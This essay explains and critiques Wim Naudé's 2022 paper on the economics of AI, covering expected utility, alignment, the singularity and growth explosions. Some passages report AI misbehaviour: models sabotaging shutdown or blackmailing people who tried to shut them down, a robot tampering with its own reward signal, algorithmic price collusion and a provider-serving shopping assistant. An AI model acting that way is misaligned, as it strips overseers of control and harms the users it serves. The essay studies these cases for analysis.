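# Wim Naudé's "The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Mythical Agents, a Singleton and the Dark Forest"

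## The 2022 paper and the economics behind it

*The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* is a 102-page paper by Wim Naudé, an economist of innovation and development. IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn, published it in November 2022 as discussion paper no. 15713. Economists had already written a lot about how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect jobs, wages and productivity. Naudé took up three topics he thought they had neglected.

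One topic is the singularity, a runaway rise in machine intelligence, and with it the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Another is the danger that AI, including one built by an alien civilisation, may pose to humanity's survival. Naudé borrows the image of the universe as a dark forest, in which civilisations stay silent because whoever discovers them may destroy them. The last topic, more familiar to economists, is whether *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, can help in designing AI systems whose goals agree with human values. Naudé calls this figure the Mythical Agent.

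It is an odd collection, but Naudé argues in the abstract that expected utility maximisation, a theory of choice that economics and AI research share, holds it together.

The abstract of *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* also contains two conclusions that are slightly at odds. Naudé writes that a singularity and existential risk from AI "are still science fiction", yet he wants economists to say more about existential risk. Otherwise, he argues, the subject will lose credibility through the "Pascalian fanaticism" of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future deserve great weight in present decisions. He reconciles the two by remarking in brackets that science fiction does not deter philosophers, so it need not deter economists. That is fair as far as it goes, since one can work out the economics of an event without believing that it is near.

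IZA and the index EconPapers both date the paper to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some accounts give a date of about 2021, which is wrong, since the reference list includes articles from 2022. The paper's subject codes cover the principles of individual choice, altruism between generations, technological change and economic growth.

Naudé came to these questions from development economics. According to the Economic Research Forum's page *Wim Naudé*, he graduated from the University of Warwick, held posts at Oxford, the United Nations University and Maastricht, and served for five years as an elected local councillor for the African National Congress in South Africa. He joined IZA as a research fellow in January 2013, and was at RWTH Aachen University in Germany when the 2022 paper appeared. IZA's profile *Wim Naudé* lists 66 discussion papers by him, most of them on other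 subjects.

His 2022 verdict of "science fiction" was in keeping with his earlier work on AI, which goes back at least to 2018. That year he and Nicola Dimitri, an economist at the University of Siena, wrote about the race to build a human-level AI and what governments should do about it. In 2019 he wrote on the "immediate and imagined impacts" of AI, and in 2021 he published *Artificial Intelligence: Neither Utopian Nor Apocalyptic Impacts Soon*.

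### From discussion paper to book

The description of the 2022 paper here is based on its abstract. The detailed arguments come from two shorter papers that Naudé issued in early 2023, each of which develops part of the same programme.

Naudé's *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2023, is a thought experiment about alien AI. He argues that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an artificial intelligence and that it will endanger us. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* followed in March and covers the decision theory that an AI should follow and how engineers can build it in. Naudé also wrote a newspaper article, *Longtermism* (2022), for the South African *Daily Maverick*, and described it as partly based on the 2022 paper. In it he attacked longtermism as a threat to African development.

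In the 2022 abstract, Naudé called existential risk from AI science fiction. Three months later, in the February paper, he wrote that his hypotheses, including that a human-level AI is possible, rest "not on science fiction, but on our current best speculations". The two statements may be compatible, since a hypothesis can be scientifically respectable even if the event it describes is far off, and he presents the February paper as an exercise in imagination. Still, readers could cite him as either a sceptic or a worrier.

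In May 2024 Cambridge University Press published *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a ten-chapter book by Naudé, Dimitri and Thomas Gries, an economist at Paderborn. IZA lists the book as the final place of publication for the 2022 paper and both 2023 papers. Chapter 3 clearly matches the March paper, since they share a title, but no chapter has the same title as the 2022 paper. The closest in subject is the last chapter, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Economics* (2024), by all three authors. It is 46 pages long, less than half the length of the discussion paper, so they presumably cut and reworked the material. The book's reference list, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri's *Bibliography* (2024), omits the 2022 paper, but it also omits the two 2023 papers, so this is no evidence against IZA's account.

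Gries, Naudé and Dimitri repeated the complaint about economists in *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a post on the book publisher's blog. They wrote that economists had been "relatively silent" on human-level AI, the singularity, explosive growth and the destruction of humanity, and had left the debate to philosophers and computer scientists. They also wrote that most of the book's chapters use economic models, and that these show AI will neither take all our jobs nor lead to human extinction. This forecast goes further than Naudé's 2022 phrase "still science fiction", which was a judgement about the present. It is hard to see how models of growth or investment could establish the forecast, since such a model includes an AI that turns on its makers only if the modeller puts one in. The claim about extinction therefore needs other support.

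Naudé addressed the discussion paper to economists, but other economists have hardly responded to it. IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists only one work that cites *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, and that work is Naudé's own *Melancholy Hues*, a 2023 paper on green growth, degrowth and the collapse of societies. The database may well miss citations by philosophers or computer scientists, and some readers will have gone to the book instead, for which Cambridge's page lists two citations.

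### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

The AI systems of 2022 were what Naudé calls narrow, meaning that each did well within a limited range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Superintelligence, which Naudé abbreviates as ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

Naudé sometimes writes "AGI/ASI" as if they were the same, though the difference matters a great deal for some purposes. A machine that could do whatever an office worker does, equally well and for less money, would greatly affect the labour market, and economists can study that with ordinary tools. But the classic arguments about extinction mostly require a machine that can outwit all of humanity together.

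Naudé uses Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which is the risk that an event would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers more than extinction, so a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown might count even if nobody died in setting it up. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would not count if humanity recovered.

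### Expected utility

Expected utility puts a single number on an uncertain prospect. List the possible outcomes and give each a utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Multiply each utility by the probability of its outcome, and add up the results. For a gamble L with outcomes C₁ to Cₖ and probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

EU(L) = p₁U(C₁) + p₂U(C₂) + … + pₖU(Cₖ)

An agent that follows the theory chooses, among the gambles open to it, the one with the highest total.

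Suppose that an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it receives. On the toss of a fair coin, gamble A pays $36 or $64, and gamble B pays nothing or $144. B has the higher average payout, $72 against $50, but the agent takes A because its expected utility is ½ × 6 + ½ × 8 = 7, while B's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 12 = 6. The agent values A the same as a sure $49 and B the same as a sure $36. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. Each further dollar adds less utility than the one before (the utility function is concave), and the chance of $144 does not make up for the chance of getting nothing. An agent whose utility rose linearly with money would be risk-neutral and take B.

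Naudé traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to solve the St Petersburg paradox. A gambler tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible length of the game adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the average winnings. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli's answer was that people weigh the utility of the prizes rather than the prizes themselves. The square-root agent, for instance, would value the game at about $5.83.

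In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put the theory on its modern footing by proving that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. Naudé lists three of these conditions. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means, roughly, that however good or bad an outcome is, a small enough change in its probability can be offset by something else. Textbooks add a further condition, independence, which Naudé leaves out. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. It belongs on the list because it makes the agent weigh utilities in strict proportion to their probabilities, and because people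 in experiments are known to violate it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are with dice. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to an agent's own degrees of belief, which the agent revises as evidence comes in. The theory needs this extension to apply to extinction or alien civilisations, because there is no record of past frequencies for either.

Economists like the theory because it turns a vague idea, that people pursue their goals sensibly, into something they can calculate with. They also argue that a rational agent ought to obey it. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap and, after three swaps, end up with what it started with, minus three cents. Naudé makes the general point that agents who do not try to maximise expected utility are open to exploitation, and adds that evolutionary pressure will eventually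 remove them. That seems too strong as a prediction about people, since many of them do not maximise expected utility and still survive.

AI researchers had a more practical reason. To build a machine that acts well, they must define acting well in a form that a computer can improve on, and a quantity to maximise provides this. For an image classifier, designers write down a loss function, which measures how wrong its labels are, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights to make the expected loss as small as possible. Naudé observes that putting a minus sign in front of the loss turns it into a utility. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the reward serves as the utility. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) starts from the observation that AI research builds agents to achieve objectives given the available actions and information, which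 is how economists already model people.

Naudé relies on this common ground to join his topics. If AI systems are expected utility maximisers, then homo economicus is a first sketch of how they will behave. A system that can learn where it failed to maximise utility can correct itself, and Naudé sees this self-correction as a possible route to the runaway improvement of the singularity. In the February paper, an alien AI also weighs payoffs when it decides whether to answer a signal from Earth or to strike.

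Expected utility theory does link these topics, but more loosely than the abstract suggests, because it is used differently in each. In a classifier, expected utility is a specification that engineers wrote and can inspect. Applied to aliens, it is a guess about their motives. In deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, it is a rule for how people ought to choose, and its success in training image classifiers is no reason to follow it there.

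This last use of the theory gives Naudé trouble. A very small probability multiplied by a large enough value can outweigh any alternative. This is how some longtermists conclude that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than a great many lives today, and it is what Naudé means by "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. In the newspaper article he calls it a faulty use of expected value maximisation. Bernoulli's remedy does not fix this, though. If the St Petersburg prizes are raised from 2ⁿ to 4ⁿ dollars, the game has infinite expected utility even for the risk-averse square-root agent.

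Naudé therefore adds a second remedy in the March paper: the agent should ignore outcomes with very small probabilities before maximising. This stops the runaway multiplication, but the rule is not part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and Naudé does not specify a cut-off where he proposes it. A threshold high enough to dismiss the longtermists' smallest probabilities may also dismiss some of the existential risks that he wants economists to study.

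## The perfectly rational agent as a model for AI

In his March 2023 paper, Naudé recommends expected utility theory for AI systems, though with reservations. He also asks how to build the theory into these systems, which leads him to the alignment problem, where he thinks economists can contribute.

### Machina economicus

People often don't choose as homo economicus would. Suppose they can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely than red. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if the opposite were true. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Daniel Ellsberg published this paradox in 1961, and the usual explanation is that people dislike unknown odds.

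Machines need not share this dislike, and Naudé argues that AI developers have in effect screened out the awkward decision-makers by choosing ones that are not human. He calls these agents *machina economicus*, a term from Parkes and Wellman (2015), who wrote in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers aim to build a synthetic homo economicus.

The screening argument suits a system whose designers specify its objective and little else. It suits language models less well, because they learn from human text and can pick up human quirks. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that where these models depart from perfect rationality, they may show the same biases as people.

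Naudé also relies on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-improving systems will find and remove their own irrationalities in ways that humans cannot. Naudé concludes that error correction will "inevitably" drive AI towards homo economicus. This inference is too quick, because training corrects only the errors that designers choose to score. Training an image classifier to tell cats from dogs does not push it towards choosing consistently between gambles. Omohundro's argument concerns systems that represent their own goals and can rewrite themselves, but Naudé applies it to deep learning in general.

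A 2021 study by Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy gives him better support. They treated 200 image-classification networks as utility maximisers that trade off better decisions against the attention those decisions require. The model predicted the networks' performance with over 94% accuracy, without retraining them. So the rational agent can describe a narrow system well, even if nobody designed the system with economics in mind.

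### Bounded rationality

Naudé does not expect any real machine to be a perfect homo economicus. Finding the best action takes computing power, which the basic theory ignores. A chess program, for example, cannot check every line of play. Naudé also cites Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, but limited computing time is the tighter constraint in practice. He thinks machines are less limited than people because they can learn more easily and can unlearn their biases. He still says that the rational agent has "much to commend it", and he amends the theory to account for the resources that thinking uses.

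The amendment comes from Leibfried and Braun (2016), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*. It builds on an axiomatic account of the trade-off between utility and information by Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*. The agent should

maximise (1 − β)·E[U] − β·KL

Here E[U] is expected utility. The agent starts with a default probability p₀ of picking each option, called its prior, and has a new probability p after deliberating. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these probabilities have changed. It is the sum of p ln(p/p₀) over all options, and is zero if nothing has changed. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily KL counts against utility.

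(In the March paper the instruction to maximise covers only the first term, so that the formula subtracts a number from a lottery. This must be a slip, since Leibfried and Braun maximise the whole expression.)

The solution is to pick each option with a probability proportional to p₀ × exp[U(1 − β)/β]. Suppose option A has a utility of 10, option B has a utility of 6, and each has a prior probability of one half. At β = 0.8, (1 − β)/β is 0.25, so the gap of 4 in utility gives odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of A. The agent picks A about 73% of the time. The whole expression then comes to 1.70, against 1.60 for sticking with the prior and 1.45 for always picking A, because going from 73% to certainty raises the penalty for departing from the prior by more than it raises the utility term. At β = 0.5 the odds rise to e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the agent picks A about 98% of the time. As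 β approaches 0 the agent becomes fully rational, and as β approaches 1 it follows its prior.

The prior can matter as much as the utilities, because an agent with little capacity to think mostly repeats its habits. If the agent had started with a 10% chance of picking A, it would pick A about 23% of the time at β = 0.8 and 86% at β = 0.5.

Thinking less can sometimes help. Leibfried and Braun used the information cost to train networks that read handwritten digits, and found that it kept them from fitting the training examples too closely. But the formula covers only one kind of limit. The agent in the example already knows that its two options are worth 10 and 6, and the formula penalises it only for changing its behaviour. β does not capture an agent's failure to think of option C or its mistakes about what A is worth.

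### Do language models fit?

Naudé had little evidence about language models when he wrote. By late 2025, Hadfield and Koh could cite experiments in which language models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility. But they warned economists against just relabelling the people in their economic models as AI agents, because the evidence was thin and might not hold for the next generation of systems. Small differences between AI and human behaviour might also grow once many agents interact in a market.

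Hadfield and Koh's last reason is that a designer cannot write a reward for an AI system that covers every situation, just as an employer cannot write a contract that does. They mention a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model also began recommending that users with marital trouble hire an assassin.

Later experiments support both the finding and the warning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. This is a limited form of rationality, because the estimates themselves can be wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how Tak and colleagues tested whether models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, including independence. Violations were widespread, but models that reasoned more before answering satisfied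 the conditions substantially better.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models a choice between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one with both a lower expected return and a higher risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. But changing an investment's position in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. Each model had to answer with a single token (a unit of text), so the experiment measured something closer to an immediate response than to deliberation.

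Homo economicus also acts on its preferences, and AI models fit this part of the description less well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or lives saved in different countries. A utility ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work for an outcome the model ranked high beat work for one it ranked low 51% of the time, no better than chance.

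The models could have done better, since their work under a plain instruction to try hard won 77% of its comparisons. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they were not simply ignoring the promises, because promising to fund something harmful made their work worse. Most likely, the ranking describes how a model answers questions about outcomes and has little to do with how hard it works. An economist who treated the ranking as a utility function in the full sense would predict the model's behaviour badly.

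### Instrumental goals

Naudé calls an AI aligned if it does what it is supposed to do without causing harm, and value-aligned if it shares human values. He sees three parts of the alignment problem to which economists could contribute. The first is instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Economists are familiar with these, since a consumer will want money whatever goods they want to buy. Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal will likewise be driven to protect themselves and acquire resources.

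The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its utility function gives people no weight, so it would harm them without malice. Real systems have shown milder signs of self-protection. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

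One proposed remedy goes back to Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that agents should *satisfice*, or look for an option that is good enough. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want to replace optimisation with satisficing. They come from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries, and they argue that an AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. Their version of satisficing requires an AI to meet several thresholds at once, without trading one off against another. The thresholds come from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks unmet human needs and whose outer ring marks the planet's ecological limits. They write that an AI tasked with getting humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to cause a paperclip disaster than one told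 to maximise GDP.

That seems right as a comparison, but satisficing is harder to define than it looks. An agent with a utility of 1 if every threshold is met and 0 otherwise is still an expected utility maximiser. It will maximise the probability of success, and may seize a great many resources to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%. If a 99% chance is good enough, the agent has no reason to prefer a gentle plan to a ruthless one when both meet that standard. The designers would have to rule out the ruthless plans in advance, which is the original problem. O'Neill and colleagues do say that satisficing means more than stopping once the minima are reached, but their proposal works better as a guide for policy than as a decision rule for a machine. They also prefer AI tools directed by people over agents that act on their own. Relying on such tools would reduce the danger more directly,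 though developers are now competing to build agents.

The other remedy Naudé discusses is to leave the AI uncertain about its utility function and have it learn from people what they want. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction, but learning what people want is difficult. Naudé cites a simulation by Artem Kuriksha in which agents that had learned to save sensibly when poor saved badly once they were rich, and vice versa. He also repeats a warning that an AI might learn human values from our most popular television shows, such as *Game of Thrones*.

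Some AI agents work out what a user wants by asking a language model how much that person would pay for various things. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested six models in this role, using flights, apartments and hotels, and found the answers so inconsistent that no single utility function could reproduce them. An agent that maximised a utility function fitted to such answers would be acting on preferences that the model's own answers don't support.

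### Utility functions that change

Naudé adds that an aligned utility function may not stay aligned. He includes *wireheading*, where an agent interferes with its own reward, and self-delusion, where it tampers with its observations. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Strictly, though, the robot's utility function has not changed. It rewarded a clean image from the start, and the designers wrongly assumed that only a clean floor would produce one. A more stable utility function would not help, because the objective was badly written.

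An expected utility maximiser normally has good reason not to change its goals, because a future self with different goals would serve its present ones less well. Hadfield and Koh point out an exception in strategic settings. A negotiator who badly wants a deal tends to get poor terms, so an agent might make itself want the deal less in order to get more of what it wants now. Naudé describes another exception, in which an agent that fails because its picture of the world was wrong may drop its goal and adopt a new one. Developers would like values to guide that change, but he reports that they do not yet know how to program this.

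It is not obvious that a language model has a single utility function to stabilise. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. A developer who tests a model's values in one setting may therefore learn little about its values in another.

### Coordination among many agents

Even well-aligned agents can produce bad results together. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When AI systems learn side by side, there is a further difficulty, because each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Naudé suggests that developers should design the rules of the game, which economists call mechanism design, as well as the players. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays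 the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

Software can sometimes cooperate where people could not. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical result by Moshe Tennenholtz in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But cooperation among machines can harm everyone else. In laboratory experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, which serves their owners as intended but makes customers pay more. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations.

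Naudé adds a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and may have different interests or better information. Following the economist Dirk Wagner, he treats the user as the principal and both the AI system and its provider as agents. For example, a user may ask a shopping assistant for the cheapest flight while the provider earns a commission on a more expensive one. The user can hardly check, because the system handles information much faster and its workings are opaque. Economists have more ready-made theory for this problem than for the other two Naudé raises.

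### Small worlds

Naudé reaches a surprisingly calm conclusion, starting from Savage's own restriction of his theory to small worlds. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains that in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are some bridges you can cross only when you come to them. Roulette is a small world because a player can list every outcome and every bet, whereas founding a company is a large one because some of what may happen will not have occurred to anyone.

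Naudé infers that expected utility confines AI to small worlds, and gives chatbots and search engines as examples. He writes that concerns about alignment are therefore less urgent, and that the risks of narrow AI are "perhaps better labelled safety issues, rather than alignment issues".

The inference is invalid because Savage's restriction concerns where the theory gives good advice, and a company can still use a machine elsewhere. A maximiser in a large world still acts, but on an incomplete list of possibilities. If anything, that makes alignment more urgent, because the worst failures come from situations that the designers did not foresee. The change of label does not achieve much either. Naudé says that the alignment problem arises if an AI can repeatedly improve itself, yet he defines alignment only as a system doing what it is supposed to do and no harm. The shopping assistant that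 favours its provider does not meet that definition, even though it does not improve itself.

Chatbots were a poor example even in 2023. A language model does learn in something like a small world, where it predicts the next token from a fixed list. But people then use the trained model for whatever they like, and nobody has listed the possible situations in advance.

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how far this has gone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects in many lines of work to measure how often an AI's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 41.3% for that model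 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and direct hundreds of subordinate agents.

Part of Naudé's view still holds. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard expected of an employee. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow AI. But they define a narrow system as one that performs a single function, and that definition no longer fits models that can take on freelance projects across many trades.

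Today's agents, then, do work in large worlds, though unreliably. An agent that spends days on an ambiguous brief has to decide many things the client never mentioned. Whether it decides them as the client would have wanted is a question of alignment, even if the agent never modifies its own code.

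## The singularity, the singleton and the risk of extinction

In February 2023 Naudé described where an AI's ability to repeatedly improve itself might lead. In March he wrote that no AI could yet do this.

### From narrow AI to a singleton

In the path Naudé assembles from the AI literature, narrow systems based on deep learning become more capable as developers make them larger. Scaling eventually produces a "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a system designed to understand, modify and improve itself. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Past some threshold, its capabilities jump suddenly in a "hard take-off", and it soon becomes a superintelligence. This is the intelligence explosion, which the philosopher David Chalmers equates with the singularity. The AI becomes a singleton within forty years of reaching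 superintelligence.

The forty years come from a 2020 paper by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger and begin when superintelligence arrives. Naudé gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050, citing a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, but her forecast was about "transformative" AI, which need not be superintelligent. Naudé also expected "robotic brains by 2024".

The last step is the least well supported. A singleton is defined by its power, so a world government run by humans would also be one. To become a singleton, an AI must outpace or absorb all its rivals, and Naudé does not explain why one system would succeed. Whether it could succeed depends partly on how fast a small lead grows.

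### When growth becomes infinite

Economists also write about a singularity in economic output. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computing could make growth accelerate without limit. This would require computers and software to be good enough substitutes for labour and other inputs that the economy could grow by accumulating more of them, but it would not require a machine that rewrites itself. He tested for signs of this and concluded that the singularity was not near.

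The two singularities could occur separately. A superintelligence might exist for years before it had much effect on GDP, and an economy might automate nearly all its work without any system that outwits humanity.

Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In Type II output becomes infinite in finite time. A simple equation shows how the second kind arises. Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and suppose that output rises with it. Let technology grow at the rate

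g = g₀ × A^ε

If ε is zero, growth stays at g₀ for ever. If ε is negative, growth slows down. If ε is positive, better technology speeds up its own improvement, and the solution is

A(t) = (1 − ε·g₀·t)^(−1/ε)

The bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, after 1/(ε·g₀) years. With g₀ = 2% and ε = 0.5, that is 100 years. Growth accelerates slowly at first. After 50 years technology has risen fourfold and grows at 4% a year. After 90 years it has risen a hundredfold and grows at 20% a year, and after 99 years it has risen ten-thousandfold. Steady growth at 2% would have raised it about sevenfold over the same 99 years.

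Any positive ε eventually gives an explosion, though at ε = 0.1 it takes 500 years. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on the sign of ε, which automating research could change. Suppose that technology's growth rate is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort, λ is how strongly effort raises growth, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed, ε is −β and growth slows. If AI systems do the research and their effective number rises in proportion to A, ε is λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, ε is 0.5, as in the example. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research also needs data and computing power for experiments. If shortages of these mean that research effort rises only in proportion to A^0.4, ε is −0.1 and there is no explosion.

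*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same contest as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When this ratio is below 1, the effects of each improvement weaken from one development cycle to the next. The ratio need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability, which casts doubt on the intelligence threshold in Naudé's path. Rising difficulty can also end an explosion that has already begun.

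*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed model. Research in each of many sectors makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, a singularity followed within six years when AI did all the software research and other sectors were 5% automated. Bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

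A finite planet cannot produce infinite output, so the model must fail before that date. But growth of 20% a year would be unlike anything in economic history, and an explosion that ended there would still matter a great deal. The six-year figure also depends on the full automation of software research, which the simulation takes as its starting point.

The equation also gives some support to the idea of a singleton. Suppose two AI projects follow the 100-year path, one of them a year behind the other. After 50 years the leader is 4% ahead, but after 99 years its technology is four times as advanced. At steady growth of 2% the lead would have stayed at 2%. This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also describes the opposite case, in which improvements spread between organisations and the whole field becomes self-amplifying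 even though no single developer is self-amplifying. An intelligence explosion of that kind might leave many powerful systems and no singleton.

### How the "science fiction" verdict has aged

Naudé was already sceptical in his 2021 article, *Artificial Intelligence: Neither Utopian Nor Apocalyptic Impacts Soon*, which concluded that neither massive job losses nor a singularity was imminent. He argued that deep learning was expensive and hard for most businesses to adopt, and that it might not be the route to superintelligence. He also cited Amara's Law as a caution, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The 2022 abstract, which uses the phrase "science fiction", is blunter and omits this caution. In January 2024, he and two co-authors used simulations to find that a growth explosion would need very specific and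 perhaps unlikely parameter values.

By late 2026 there was evidence to weigh against this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that some version of the self-improvement loop already operates, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. A harder condition to meet is that the loop sustains itself, so that progress accelerates even if computing power and the number of human researchers do not grow.

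Data from OpenAI show that its base models have recently begun to improve much faster, but do not show why. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published in November, reports how well these models predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

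An AI that speeds up its own development might leave such a trace, but so might a company catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the bend coincides with Spud, a model that brought two years of research to fruition at once. That explanation is at least as plausible as self-acceleration, and if it is right, the pace may not last.

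Other measures are mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, but attributed it to reasoning models, a change in method that could happen without AI having automated research. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two broader capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

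There is little more direct evidence on automated research. Few good benchmarks test whether AI agents can improve the algorithms that train AI, and most have either no human score for comparison or one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent that solves textbook problems well might also be unable to improve a leading laboratory's highly optimised methods. Researchers' estimates of how much AI raises their own productivity include about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model and about twofold in a METR study. Both reports include warnings to treat these figures with caution. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe people working faster with AI, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume full automation.

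So the 2021 forecast has held for five years, but Naudé's description of recursive self-improvement as "science fiction" has held up less well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also describes a proposal by Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that each laboratory commit not to cross set limits on measures such as loss until it can understand and monitor its systems well enough. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate what their products may become, but these two chief scientists are now discussing how to control the process.

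### Pascal's mugging

Naudé's other complaint in the abstract was about the "Pascalian fanaticism" of longtermism. The St Petersburg game shows how such fanaticism arises, since ever larger prizes make up for ever smaller probabilities. Pascal's mugging, which Naudé mentions in the March paper, applies the same reasoning to a swindle. A stranger with no weapon asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with a thousand trillion happy days. The passer-by thinks there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. The expected gain is still a thousand happy days, so by this reasoning he should hand over the wallet. If he is more doubtful, the stranger can promise more days.

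Naudé finds the same structure in Bostrom's claim that lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a mere 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10²⁰ human lives. For that to be true, the expected number of future lives must be at least 10⁴⁰. The claim depends almost entirely on that number, which nobody can check.

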